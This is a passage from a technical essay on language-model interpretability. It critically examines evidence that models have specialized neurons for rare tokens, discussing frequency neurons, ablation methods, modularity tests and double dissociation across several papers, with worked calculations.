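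A model can also copy by more than one route. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy concepts, and reports that few heads, if any, are causally important for both. A familiar word might therefore benefit from both routes, while a rare fragment with no clear meaning depends on token copying alone. No one appears to have tested this across frequency bands. If token copying alone were good enough, accuracy would be the same in every band even if familiar words used both routes.

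Models that copy accurately can differ in how many induction heads they have. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters with versions that have an added copying component. The modified models copied random sequences better but had only 4 induction heads on sequences of length 128, while the ordinary models had 13 to 15.

### What accuracy near 100% hides

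Accuracy doesn't measure how strongly a model prefers the correct token. A model answers correctly when the correct token's lead, meaning its score minus the highest score of any other token, is positive. If leads follow a bell curve across prompts, Pythia-70m's accuracies of 67.0% on common tokens and 30.1% on rare ones imply that rare tokens lower its average lead by 0.96 standard deviations. The table assumes the same reduction for stronger hypothetical models.

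| Average lead on common tokens (standard deviations) | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, rare | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 (Pythia-70m) | 67.0% | 30.1% | 36.9 |
| 2.00 | 97.7% | 85.1% | 12.6 |
| 3.09 | 99.9% | 98.3% | 1.6 |

The disadvantage for rare tokens is the same in every row, but it is barely visible in the strongest model's accuracy. The last row would correspond to about four errors on rare tokens and none on common ones with 225 prompts, the size of the test sets Bayat Makou and colleagues used for their circuits.

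Their larger models also ranked the correct token among the five most likely answers at least 99% of the time. Where accuracy was lowest, at 92.9%, the correct token therefore ranked second to fifth in about six of every seven errors. This fits a copying mechanism that works on rare tokens but sometimes scores them slightly below another token.

Probability shows how close such cases are. Niu and colleagues measured the logarithm of the probability that Pythia-12b gave the correct token early in training, and again found that the more common ranges improved earlier and faster. The logit difference, which compares the correct token with one chosen competitor, is

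score(correct) − score(competitor) = log(p_correct / p_competitor)

If the correct token has a probability of 0.5 and the competitor 0.1, the difference is 1.6. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, the difference is 6.9, although the answer counts as correct in both cases. The choice of competitor matters because a common token has an advantage from its base rate. Choosing a competitor from the same frequency band as the correct token would limit that advantage to about 1.25.

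Agreement on single examples can show whether two systems with similar accuracy also fail on the same prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared pairs of circuits extracted from the four larger models, and found that they agreed on whether an example was answered correctly in 78% to 93% of cases. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88% and 96%, depending on the model. Two circuits with unrelated errors would agree about 79% of the time at the lower accuracy (0.88² + 0.12²) and 92% at the higher, so we can learn little from the raw agreement about whether the circuits fail on the same prompts. Circuits from different bands agreed 1 to 3 percentage points more often than circuits from the same band, whereas we would expect them to agree less often if each band's circuits had their own characteristic errors.

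## Removing the neurons that matter most for rare tokens

Ablation directly tests whether a model's predictions of rare tokens depend on a particular part of the model, which recorded activations and accuracy cannot show. Several studies have ablated single neurons in a model's last MLP. These neurons can affect the output only through a final normalization step and the unembedding, so no later component can compensate for their removal. In these studies, "rare" describes the token the model is about to predict, so the neurons can respond only to the context before it.

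### Neurons that shift predictions toward or away from base rates

Stolfo and colleagues compared model predictions with the unigram distribution, which gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. In Pythia-410m, less certain predictions tended to be closer to this distribution. The researchers looked for last-layer neurons that control how close predictions are to it.

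Their test uses a list v with one entry per token, equal to the token's log frequency minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary. They mean-ablated one neuron, which changed the model's token scores from l to l′. They then restored the part of the scores that lies along v:

l″ = l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / |v|²) v

The neuron's total effect is the average absolute change in loss between l and l′. The change between l and l″ is the effect that remains when the neuron cannot act through token frequency. If the total were 0.04 and the remainder 0.01, three quarters of the effect would come through token frequency.

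Stolfo and colleagues call neurons "token frequency neurons" if they have a large share of this kind and removing them noticeably moves the predictions toward or away from the unigram distribution. They singled out five in Pythia-410m. In Pythia-1b and GPT-2 Small, the share reached about 60%. Some other neurons in those two models had a negative share, meaning their effect through frequency partly cancels their other effects.

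One of the five, neuron 417, lowers the scores of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, yet this brings the predictions closer to the unigram distribution. Stolfo and colleagues infer that without the neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur. Removing the neuron made the model more confident and reduced its loss on tokens it already predicted correctly. On repeated sequences, however, the neuron became more active, and removing it made the model less confident. Shifting scores toward rare tokens can apparently raise or lower the model's confidence, depending on which tokens it already favours.

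These neurons are good evidence that models use token frequency, but not that rare tokens have a separate mechanism, because each neuron adjusts scores across the whole vocabulary by a single rule. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) attributes the neurons' effect to an underlying direction in the residual stream. Any neuron or attention head that writes along this direction changes how much the model relies on base rates.

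### A plateau that appears only for rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons with an unusually large influence on rare tokens. They adapted the mean ablation that Stolfo and colleagues had used. If x is the final state of the residual stream, n the neuron's activation, n̄ its average and w its list of output weights, the ablated state is

x̃ = x + (n̄ − n)w

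and the neuron's influence is

Δloss = average of |loss(x) − loss(x̃)|

They took the average activation over 25,088 tokens from C4, a public collection of web text, and measured influence on correctly spelled English words in the rarer half of the frequency distribution.

They then ranked the neurons and plotted the logarithm of influence against the logarithm of rank. Neurons in the middle of the ranking fell on a straight line, which is the mark of a power law:

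log(influence) ≈ −κ log(rank) + β

The least influential 87% of neurons fell below the line, and the top 1.7% lay above it. Liu and colleagues call this top group the plateau, although influence within it still falls with rank at about the same slope as before, but from a higher level. The last MLP of Pythia-410m has 4,096 neurons, so 1.7% would be about 70. The plateau was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

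To test whether the plateau was specific to rare tokens or a general feature of the layer, two later papers, *No Clustering, No Routing* (Liu, 2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), ranked the neurons separately for rare and common tokens. Both found a plateau for rare tokens and none for common ones, in GPT-2 as well as Pythia models. On the logarithmic scale, 95% of neurons lay within 0.1 of Liu's fitted line for common tokens, while the top 15 to 20 neurons for rare tokens lay more than 0.5 above it.

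| | *Emergent Specialization* | *No Clustering, No Routing* | *Distributed Specialization* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | Below the 50th percentile, English words only | Below the 50th percentile | Below the 15th percentile, without the very rarest |
| Common tokens | Left out | Above the 50th percentile | Above the 15th percentile |
| Size of plateau | 1.7% of neurons | Top 15–20 neurons | About 1% of neurons |
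| Co-activation clusters, compared with random neurons | Weak and uneven correlations | No difference | Higher in all five models, significant in one |

The definition of "rare" varied between papers and sometimes within one. The appendix to *No Clustering, No Routing* defines rare tokens as those that occur fewer than 100 times in OpenWebText and common tokens as those that occur more than 10,000 times, which doesn't match the even split in the main text. The plateau appeared under each definition, and *Distributed Specialization* reports that its pattern also held at other thresholds, so the result probably doesn't depend on one convenient cut-off. Liu's even split also helps because a cut at the 15th percentile could leave few rare tokens, making their averages noisy.

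Excluding the rarest tokens limits the result more. Liu and colleagues removed all tokens below the "elbow", the point where the frequency curve bends, because the neurons' effects on them were inconsistent. The plateau therefore concerns moderately rare tokens, and the very rarest, for which a dedicated mechanism might seem most plausible, remain unexplained.

The formula also takes the absolute value of the change in loss, so a high rank does not prove that the model predicts rare tokens better with the neuron than without it. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.5 on half of the rare tokens and lowers it by 0.5 on the other half. The average loss on these tokens does not change, but the neuron scores 0.5, the same as one whose removal raises the loss by 0.5 on every rare token. *Emergent Specialization* does distinguish neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress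 them, and both kinds appear among the most influential.

### The same change in score costs more when a token is unlikely

Comparing loss changes between rare and common tokens has a further problem, which the following calculation illustrates. It does not come from any of the papers. If a token has probability p and removing a neuron lowers its score by d, with all other scores unchanged, the loss (−log p) rises by

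d + log(1 − p + p·e⁻ᵈ)

The table gives this increase for several starting probabilities.

| Starting probability | Score falls by 0.05 | Score falls by 0.5 | Score falls by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.28 | 1.43 |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.46 | 1.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.50 | 2.00 |

If removing a neuron lowers a token's score by 0.5, the loss rises by 0.06 when the token's probability was 0.9, and by 0.50 when it was 0.001. Models usually give rare tokens lower probabilities, so a neuron that affects the scores of rare and common tokens equally could look eight times as influential for rare ones, even if it isn't specialized.

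This cannot explain the plateau by itself. Multiplying every neuron's influence by eight would raise the whole curve on a logarithmic plot without changing its shape. The multiplier is also smaller for stronger neurons. Between the top and bottom rows of the table, the multiplier is 9.8 when the score falls by 0.05 but only about 4 when the score falls by 2, so the strongest neurons would stand out slightly less on rare tokens. But the calculation does mean that a larger loss change on rare tokens is not evidence that a neuron matters more for them than for common ones.

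### Neurons that serve every token can stand out on rare ones

A plateau can appear for rare tokens alone only if some neurons gain more influence than others when the researcher switches from common to rare tokens. Token frequency neurons would gain influence in this way. Suppose that removing one changes every token's score by 0.1 times that token's log frequency. The loss then changes by roughly 0.1 times the gap between the correct token's log frequency and the average log frequency of the tokens the model expects. If the correct token is as common as the expected ones, the gap is zero and the loss barely changes. If it is 1,000 times rarer, the gap is 6.9 and the loss changes by about 0.69. The neuron would therefore rank near the top for rare tokens and much lower for common ones, even though its effect on the scores follows the same rule for both.

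Entropy neurons, which Stolfo and colleagues studied in the same paper, could have a similar effect. They write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. Their output makes the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalization shrinks the whole vector, including the parts that determine the token scores. The model becomes less confident but usually ranks the tokens in the same order. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that mean-ablating the three strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium changed the loss substantially but had little effect on which tokens the models predicted.

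If removing an entropy neuron enlarged every score by 5%, the loss would change by about 0.05 times the gap between the probability-weighted average score and the correct token's score. The change would be 0.4 for an unexpected token with a gap of 8 and almost nothing for a token the model confidently predicted, so rare tokens, which are more often unexpected, would tend to be affected more.

Researchers could easily check whether such neurons make up the plateau. Stolfo and colleagues identified both types in Pythia-410m, which Liu and colleagues also studied, but none of the three papers reports how much the groups overlap. Researchers could also repeat the ranking after restoring the frequency component of the scores, or with the normalization scale held fixed. If the plateau disappeared, shared mechanisms for adjusting confidence would explain it.

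To deal with the loss scale, researchers could match rare and common tokens by starting probability, so that an unexpected rare word is compared with an equally unexpected common one. They could also measure how far the correct token's score moves relative to its competitors, which avoids the compression of loss changes at high probabilities. The papers describe neither control. Liu's appendix describes matching tokens by length, part of speech and position in the sentence, much as Bayat Makou and colleagues matched their bands for word length. Tokens matched in all these respects can still start from very different probabilities.

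Mean ablation can also exaggerate the contrast between rare and common tokens. If a neuron's activation is 1 before rare tokens and 0.2 before common ones, and one token in a hundred is rare, its average activation is 0.208. Mean ablation replaces the activation with that average, which changes it by 0.792 before rare tokens but only 0.008 before common ones. The neuron then seems irrelevant to common tokens even if the model relies on the 0.2. Liu describes plateau neurons as "largely inactive" when the model processes common tokens. A low influence score cannot show this, because a neuron with the same nonzero activation on every token would also have no influence under mean ablation.

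### Do the plateau neurons act together?

If rare tokens had a dedicated subnetwork, its neurons would probably activate together. *Distributed Specialization* tests this by measuring the effective dimension of a group of neurons, which is the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in their activations. Dividing the effective dimension by the number of neurons gives a ratio that is lower when the neurons' activations duplicate one another.

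| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 |

The difference is in the same direction in every model, and Liu and colleagues interpret it as coordination, but it is modest. Describing a group of 100 plateau neurons would take 72 to 81 components, so most of the variation is not shared between neurons.

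Unequal variance could also produce ratios this low, even if the neurons aren't coordinated. If 100 neurons fluctuate independently and vary equally, explaining 95% of their variance takes 95 components. If 25 of them vary four times as widely as the rest, it takes only 77. A ranking by influence favours neurons whose activations vary widely from their average, so the plateau may well contain a few highly variable ones. Rescaling each neuron to the same variance would remove the problem, but the papers don't mention doing this.

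*Emergent Specialization* also gives mixed evidence. It reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.41 between the activations of plateau neurons, compared with 0.03 for random neurons. But the correlations in its appendix are only 0.004 to 0.052 within the boosting and suppressing groups. In GPT-2 Large, both groups had slightly lower correlations than random neurons.

The discrepancy may arise because correlation subtracts each neuron's average activation and cosine similarity does not. Two neurons that fluctuate independently around an average of 1, with a standard deviation of 1.2, have a correlation of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1/(1 + 1.2²), or 0.41. The high similarity may therefore mean only that influential neurons tend to have averages well away from zero.

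### Testing for clusters

Liu and colleagues contrast two hypotheses about how networks specialize for rare tokens. Under the modular hypothesis, a cluster of neurons with its own attention routes processes rare tokens. Under the distributed hypothesis, which they favour, the specialized neurons are scattered through a shared network that all tokens reach in the same way.

They describe the clustering test as a test of spatial organization, but neurons in an MLP have no location. Shuffling them, along with their weights, gives exactly the same network. The test instead builds a graph in which each plateau neuron is a node and the strength of an edge reflects how closely two neurons' activations are related. An algorithm divides the graph into communities and computes the modularity

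Q = (1/2m) Σ [Aᵢⱼ − kᵢkⱼ/2m]

where the sum covers pairs of neurons in the same community, Aᵢⱼ is the strength of their edge, kᵢ is the total strength of neuron i's edges and m is the total for the graph. Q is high when edges within communities are stronger than chance would predict.

*No Clustering, No Routing* measures edges by correlation. Plateau neurons scored 0.03 to 0.05 in Pythia-410m, against 0.04 for random groups, and 0.07 to 0.11 in GPT-2 XL, against 0.09. Neither difference was significant. *Distributed Specialization* uses mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, and its scores look quite different.

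| Model | Plateau neurons | Random neurons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | 0.39 | 0.17 | 2.3 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.38 | 0.15 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.34 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.31 | 0.19 | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.5 |

The difference was statistically significant only for Pythia-2.8b, and Liu and colleagues conclude from the "inconsistent pattern" that the neurons are not clustered. But the plateau scored higher in all five models, which, if anything, suggests clustering. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, this would happen by chance one time in 32.

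Even a clear result would not show whether plateau neurons form a module, because the graph contains only plateau neurons. If all of them formed one tightly connected module, with equally strong edges between every pair, the best division would be a single community. The sum of Aᵢⱼ over all pairs is 2m, and so is the sum of kᵢkⱼ/2m, so Q would be 0. A perfect module for rare tokens would therefore get the lowest possible score, while a high score would mean that the plateau splits into several subgroups. To test for a module, researchers would have to include other neurons in the graph and see whether the algorithm separates them from the plateau neurons.

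### The weights of plateau neurons

Unlike activations, weights do not depend on the text that researchers choose. Liu and colleagues put a group of neurons' weights in a matrix W, with one row per neuron, and computed the eigenvalues of WWᵀ/d, where d is the length of each row. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the weights' total size lies along one of a set of perpendicular directions. A few eigenvalues far larger than the others give the distribution a heavy tail, which one theory of neural network training links to learned structure.

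The Hill exponent α measures the tail. It is the inverse of the average of log(λᵢ/λₖ), where λₖ is the eigenvalue at which the tail begins and λᵢ is each eigenvalue in the tail. An α of 8 means that tail eigenvalues are typically about 1.13 times the threshold, and an α of 2 means about 1.65 times, so lower values indicate heavier tails. These are the exponents in *Emergent Specialization*:

| Model | Boosting neurons | Suppressing neurons | Random neurons |
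|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 4.30 | 3.97 | 6.37 |
| Pythia-410m | 3.80 | 3.43 | 7.56 |
| GPT-2 Small | 2.12 | 1.57 | 6.74 |
| GPT-2 Large | 3.30 | 1.84 | 8.31 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.01 | 1.68 | 9.33 |

This is the largest and most consistent difference in the three papers, and it grew during training. But only three of the ten groups have values below 2, which Liu and colleagues treat as the typical sign of functional specialization. All three are groups of suppressing neurons in GPT-2.

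Random neurons are also the wrong comparison. Other things being equal, a neuron's influence is proportional to the size of its output weights, so the plateau probably contains neurons with unusually large weights, as entropy neurons have. If the rows of W were perpendicular, each eigenvalue would be a row's squared length divided by d. A neuron with weights three times as large would then have an eigenvalue nine times as large, and a few such neurons would produce a heavy tail without any shared structure. Random neurons with weights of similar size would be a fairer control. The neurons that matter most for common tokens would be a better one still, because comparing the plateau with them would show whether the heavy tail is related to rarity. The papers report neither comparison.

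### Do rare tokens have their own attention routes?

The routing test starts by comparing attention patterns for rare and common tokens. The patterns correlated at 0.89, and attention was about equally concentrated on a few positions for both. *No Clustering, No Routing* and *Distributed Specialization* report these figures identically to the last digit, despite defining "rare" differently, so the two reports should count as one result. Similar attention patterns don't rule out separate routes, because a head can attend to the same position in both cases and copy different information from it.

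Liu then removed attention heads and measured how much the activation of the plateau neurons changed.

| Part removed | Pythia-410m | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| The single head with the most impact | −7.8% | −8.2% |
| A random head | −7.1% | −7.4% |
| All heads in a layer | −42.1% | −45.3% |
| A component other than attention | −1.3% | −1.1% |

The most important head had hardly more effect than a random one, which is reasonable evidence that no single head controls the plateau neurons. *Distributed Specialization* found the same in five models. A route through several heads would be harder to detect this way, since each head might contribute little alone.

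The large drop after removing a whole layer of heads is less informative. Most neurons in the last MLP depend on attention for information about earlier tokens, so random neurons might lose just as much activation. Neither paper reports how much they lose.

More importantly, the test measures activations, not the model's predictions. A conference abstract also titled *Distributed Specialization* (2025) presents single-head changes of 7–8% and whole-layer drops of 42–45% as effects on performance, but in Liu's results they are changes in plateau activation. Activations can change without affecting performance, as in network 1 of the three-neuron example, where h2 can change freely without affecting the output. A behavioural test would remove the same heads and compare the loss on rare and common tokens matched by starting probability. If rare tokens had their own route, removing it would increase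 the loss more on rare tokens than on common ones.

The neurons need a similar test. Liu acknowledges that the findings are correlational and that ablation can miss redundant parts, and the influence ranking is based on removing only one neuron at a time. None of the three papers reports removing the whole plateau at once and comparing the damage to predictions of rare and common tokens, or repeating this with an equally influential group of neurons chosen for common tokens.

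## Double dissociation and its limits

Suppose a researcher removed the whole plateau, and the model's predictions became much worse for rare tokens but only slightly worse for common ones. This would be a single dissociation, in which damage harms one function but largely spares another. It would be weak evidence of separate mechanisms, because damage to a shared mechanism also tends to hurt the harder task more.

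Imagine that one mechanism copies every token. The correct token's lead over its competitors averages 1.5 standard deviations for common tokens and 0.54 for rare ones, the same gap as in Pythia-70m. Removing part of the mechanism lowers both averages equally. If leads follow a bell curve, the accuracies are:

| | Common tokens | Rare tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 93.3% | 70.5% |
| Weak ablation (leads fall by 0.5) | 84.1% | 51.6% |
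| Strong ablation (leads fall by 3) | 6.7% | 0.7% |

The weak ablation lowers accuracy by 19 points on rare tokens and 9 on common tokens. The strong ablation lowers it by 87 points on common tokens but only 70 on rare tokens, because accuracy on rare tokens was lower to begin with. A researcher who compared only the drops could wrongly conclude that the two ablations damaged different mechanisms.

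But a shared mechanism of this kind can't fail on common tokens while still handling rare ones, since rare tokens always have the smaller lead. A double dissociation, in which removing a second part impairs common tokens but not rare ones, is stronger evidence because a difference in difficulty can explain only one of the two results.

### Selective units in image classifiers

Researchers argued about selectivity and ablation in image classifiers before they turned to language models. Many early studies had highlighted units that respond mainly to one class of image. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether networks depend on such units more than on others. They scored each unit by

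selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8.

Morcos and colleagues then set one unit at a time to zero and measured how much the loss rose on test images. In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a larger network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, it was −0.428, so zeroing the more selective units tended to raise the loss less. They concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance.

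However, they measured damage across all classes together, which makes a specialized unit look unimportant. If removing a unit halves accuracy on one class out of ten and doesn't affect the others, overall accuracy falls by at most 5 points. With 1,000 classes, it falls by at most 0.05 points. A unit whose removal lowers accuracy on every class by one point would then look at least 20 times as important.

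*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) replied that removing one unit barely changed overall accuracy but could badly reduce accuracy on particular classes. A unit's selectivity predicted the drop for those classes much better than the drop in overall accuracy. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that some units mattered for most classes, some only for specific classes and some not at all. The two sides therefore agreed on much of the data but disagreed about whether "important" should mean important for the whole task or for one part of it.

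Leavitt and Morcos argued in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) that removing single units can mislead because other units may be redundant with them, and that it can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units. So they added a term to the training loss that discouraged selectivity. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarizes the result as showing that networks do not need class-selective units, and that learning them impairs performance in some cases.

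This is good evidence that a network can manage without selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on them if training happened to produce them. Because the penalty applied to single units, training could also have built the same specialization from combinations of units that are not selective individually.

### Why beating random units is not enough

Recent studies of language models usually remove a selected group of units and compare the damage with that from removing a random group of the same size. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed their selection method from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models 240 of each and recorded every entry of the residual stream after every layer, a total of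 131,072 units in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They kept the 1% of units whose activation was most reliably higher for sentences than for made-up words.

The table gives the average score on three language benchmarks, two of grammar and one of broader understanding.

| Model | Intact | Language units removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 71.0 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
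| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.0 | 45.1 | 74.9 |

Much of this damage could come from removing very few units. Removing 46 language units from Gemma-2B lowered its average to 45.4, while removing 46 random units left it at 69.5.

The results show that the language units matter far more than most other units, but not that they matter only for language. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason about what others believe. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that language models don't show this separation, because a model without its language units can't understand a question about anything. Their design therefore has no second function that survives the damage.

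They also looked for reasoning units by comparing hard arithmetic problems with easy ones. Removing these units from Phi-3.5-Mini lowered its score on a mathematics benchmark from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units did no harm. In Qwen2.5-3B, removing units selected the same way lowered the score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but removing random units lowered it slightly more, to 39.4%.

A more demanding comparison removes parts that matter for some other task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* applies it to five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, the researchers used 1,000 examples to find the parts that repeatedly ranked among the most important, and then set those parts to zero. They report a specificity gap:

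gap = drop on task A from removing A's circuit − average drop on A from removing the other tasks' circuits

They did this with two methods for ranking parts, EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate importance without removing every part in turn. The gaps, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Parts in the circuit | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 0.7 | 5.4 |
| Individual MLP neurons | 29.4 | 26.8 |

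For most tasks, ablating the task's circuit of heads and MLPs hurt performance more than ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. These circuits would count as specialized by the standard of the language-unit study, but ablating a different task's circuit hurt performance on the same task almost as much. The conclusions held with mean ablation instead of zero ablation.

Shared MLPs explain much of the overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were whole MLPs. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so removing it also removes any neurons that other tasks depend on. Circuits of single neurons avoid this problem, but the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of the circuit for a typical example. They therefore account for little of how the model handles any particular input.

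A large gap doesn't guarantee a double dissociation either, because it is an average over tasks. For example, removing the parts found only in the addition circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. But removing the parts found only in another task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task, so the results show only a single dissociation.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, report a pattern that runs in both directions. They compared questions that require recalling a stored fact with questions that require several steps of inference, such as puzzles about the grammar of an unfamiliar language. They then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that had responded more to one kind of question than the other.

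| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall circuit | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning circuit | −3% | −14% |
| Random parts | −2% | −2% |

This is the right design, and the pattern is close to a textbook double dissociation. But there were only 30 questions of each kind, so a 15% drop is four or five questions. The researchers describe no separate set of questions for the ablations, so it is unclear whether the result would hold on questions that weren't used to choose the circuits. Their abstract mentions three model families, but the experiments used only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

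The tasks also separate recall from reasoning imperfectly. One reasoning question states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks which continent Paris is in. A model could answer this from memory. The paper also associates early layers with recall and late layers with reasoning, but its list of consistently specialized layers puts layers 1 and 2 under reasoning and layer 25 under recall.

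### Specialization that single neurons hide

Removing neurons can also miss specialization when two functions share the same neurons but use them in different combinations. Suppose that task 1 needs a signal *a*, task 2 needs a signal *b*, and each signal is either 1 or −1. The network stores them in two neurons:

x = a + b and y = a − b

Later layers recover a as (x + y)/2 and b as (x − y)/2. If we set x to zero, the recovered value of a becomes (a − b)/2. This is correct when the signals differ and zero when they match, so tasks 1 and 2 both lose their signals on the same half of all inputs. Removing y also affects both tasks equally, so no ablation of single neurons can separate them. But subtracting (x + y)/2 from both neurons removes a completely and leaves b intact.

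Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, search for such combinations. They transform a network's activations h into new coordinates

z = Qh

and assign some coordinates to task 1, some to task 2 and the rest to neither. Restricting the matrix Q gives three levels of modularity:

- **Units:** Q only reorders the neurons, so each task must have its own.
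- **Rotations:** Q can mix neurons, but the new coordinates stay at right angles to one another. The example above needs this level.
- **Linear maps:** Q can also stretch and skew the space, so the two tasks can use directions that are not at right angles.

Every reordering is an orthogonal transformation, a class that also includes rotations, and every orthogonal transformation is linear. The first level at which a dissociation appears therefore indicates how the network arranges the two functions.

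Their main test used recurrent networks, which update a single set of 256 units at every time step. Each network had learned 11 tasks modelled on neuroscience experiments. For a pair of tasks, the researchers trained Q so that a simple readout from each group of coordinates could give the right answers for one of the two tasks. They then ran the original network on new trials, set one group to zero at every step, converted the result back into ordinary activations and measured accuracy on both tasks. Converting back makes the network itself do the task without those coordinates, whereas a readout alone would only probe what the activations contain.

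To summarize the results, they defined a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(0, min(t₁, t₂) − max(c₁, c₂))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the drops in accuracy on the task that each removal targets, and c₁ and c₂ are the drops on the other task. The index compares the smaller targeted drop with the larger unintended one, so it is high only if both removals are selective. The shared copying mechanism at the start of this section would score 0 if we compared its weak and strong ablations, because the smaller targeted drop is 0.19 and the larger unintended one is 0.70.

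The two tasks in the first pair require no shared computation. In one, the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. Saha and colleagues trained one network with tanh units, whose activations range from −1 to 1, and one with softplus units, whose activations are always positive.

| Network | Units | Rotations | Linear maps |
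|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Tanh networks were thought to lack modules, and at the level of units this seems correct. About 30% of their units varied at least three times as much during one task as during the other, yet removing those units harmed performance on both tasks. Searching for a better assignment of units raised the index only to 0.08. The rotation and the linear map revealed a dissociation that no choice of units had shown.

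Training doesn't always find the best linear map. In the softplus row, the one it found scored slightly lower than the rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map. A low index may therefore mean that the functions overlap or that training failed to find the directions that separate them.

A second experiment shows how separate and shared processing can coexist. Networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour and had to report whichever a cue indicated. Units and rotations gave indices near zero, but linear maps separated motion from colour.

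| Part removed | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion coordinates | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour coordinates | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Remaining coordinates | 72.4% | 72.0% |

These averages give an index of 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Although the scale runs to 1, a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37 here, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. Removing the remaining coordinates lowered accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points. The networks therefore had parts that mattered mostly for one task and parts that mattered for both, so a double dissociation does not show that nothing is shared.

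In the same networks, regression found one direction that explained 77% of the variation in the motion evidence and another that explained 76% for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. A good fit therefore doesn't show that a network relies on a direction. The frequency direction in the Pythia models fits about as well, and removing it may have just as little effect.

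### Could a flexible map create the dissociation?

A linear map with enough freedom might separate almost anything. Saha and colleagues tested this in the motion and colour networks. Maps trained on the correct answers scored 0.261, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and an average of 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. The method also found little separation between tasks that share a computation. When one task needed everything the other did plus memory, the best index across all settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.00 in tanh networks. These controls make it unlikely that the method finds modules in recurrent networks that don't have them.

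The evidence from pretrained models is weaker because the researchers judged those models mainly by retrieval and did not remove anything to see how behaviour changed. For language models, they trained maps on 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammar but different words. They then checked whether the nearest neighbours of a new sentence shared its meaning in one group of coordinates and its grammar in the other. A score of 0 means that both groups retrieved the right kind of sentence equally often, and 1 means that only the intended group did. These are the scores for Pythia-410m when the researchers looked only at the nearest neighbour:

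| | Reordered units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

Researchers separated content from artistic style in the same way in the image model Swin-Base. An image's neighbours were 16 times as likely to share its style in the style coordinates as in the content coordinates. When the researchers only reordered the units, the ratio was 1.1.

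Retrieval shows that the two kinds of information can be separated in the activations but, like a probe, it can't show that the model uses them separately. Saha and colleagues recognize this and propose further tests, such as whether removing the content coordinates stops an image model from recognizing objects but doesn't affect its judgments of texture.

Applying linear maps to token frequency would raise a further problem. The frequency bands contain different tokens, so removing the directions that identify the rare ones would stop a model from copying them, even if it copies every token by the same rule. As with probes, a linear map could also separate any two small groups of tokens in a model with enough dimensions, including two random halves of the same band. A convincing test would find the directions using some rare tokens, remove those directions while the model copies other rare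 tokens, and compare the result with the same test on random groups of tokens.

### Backup components

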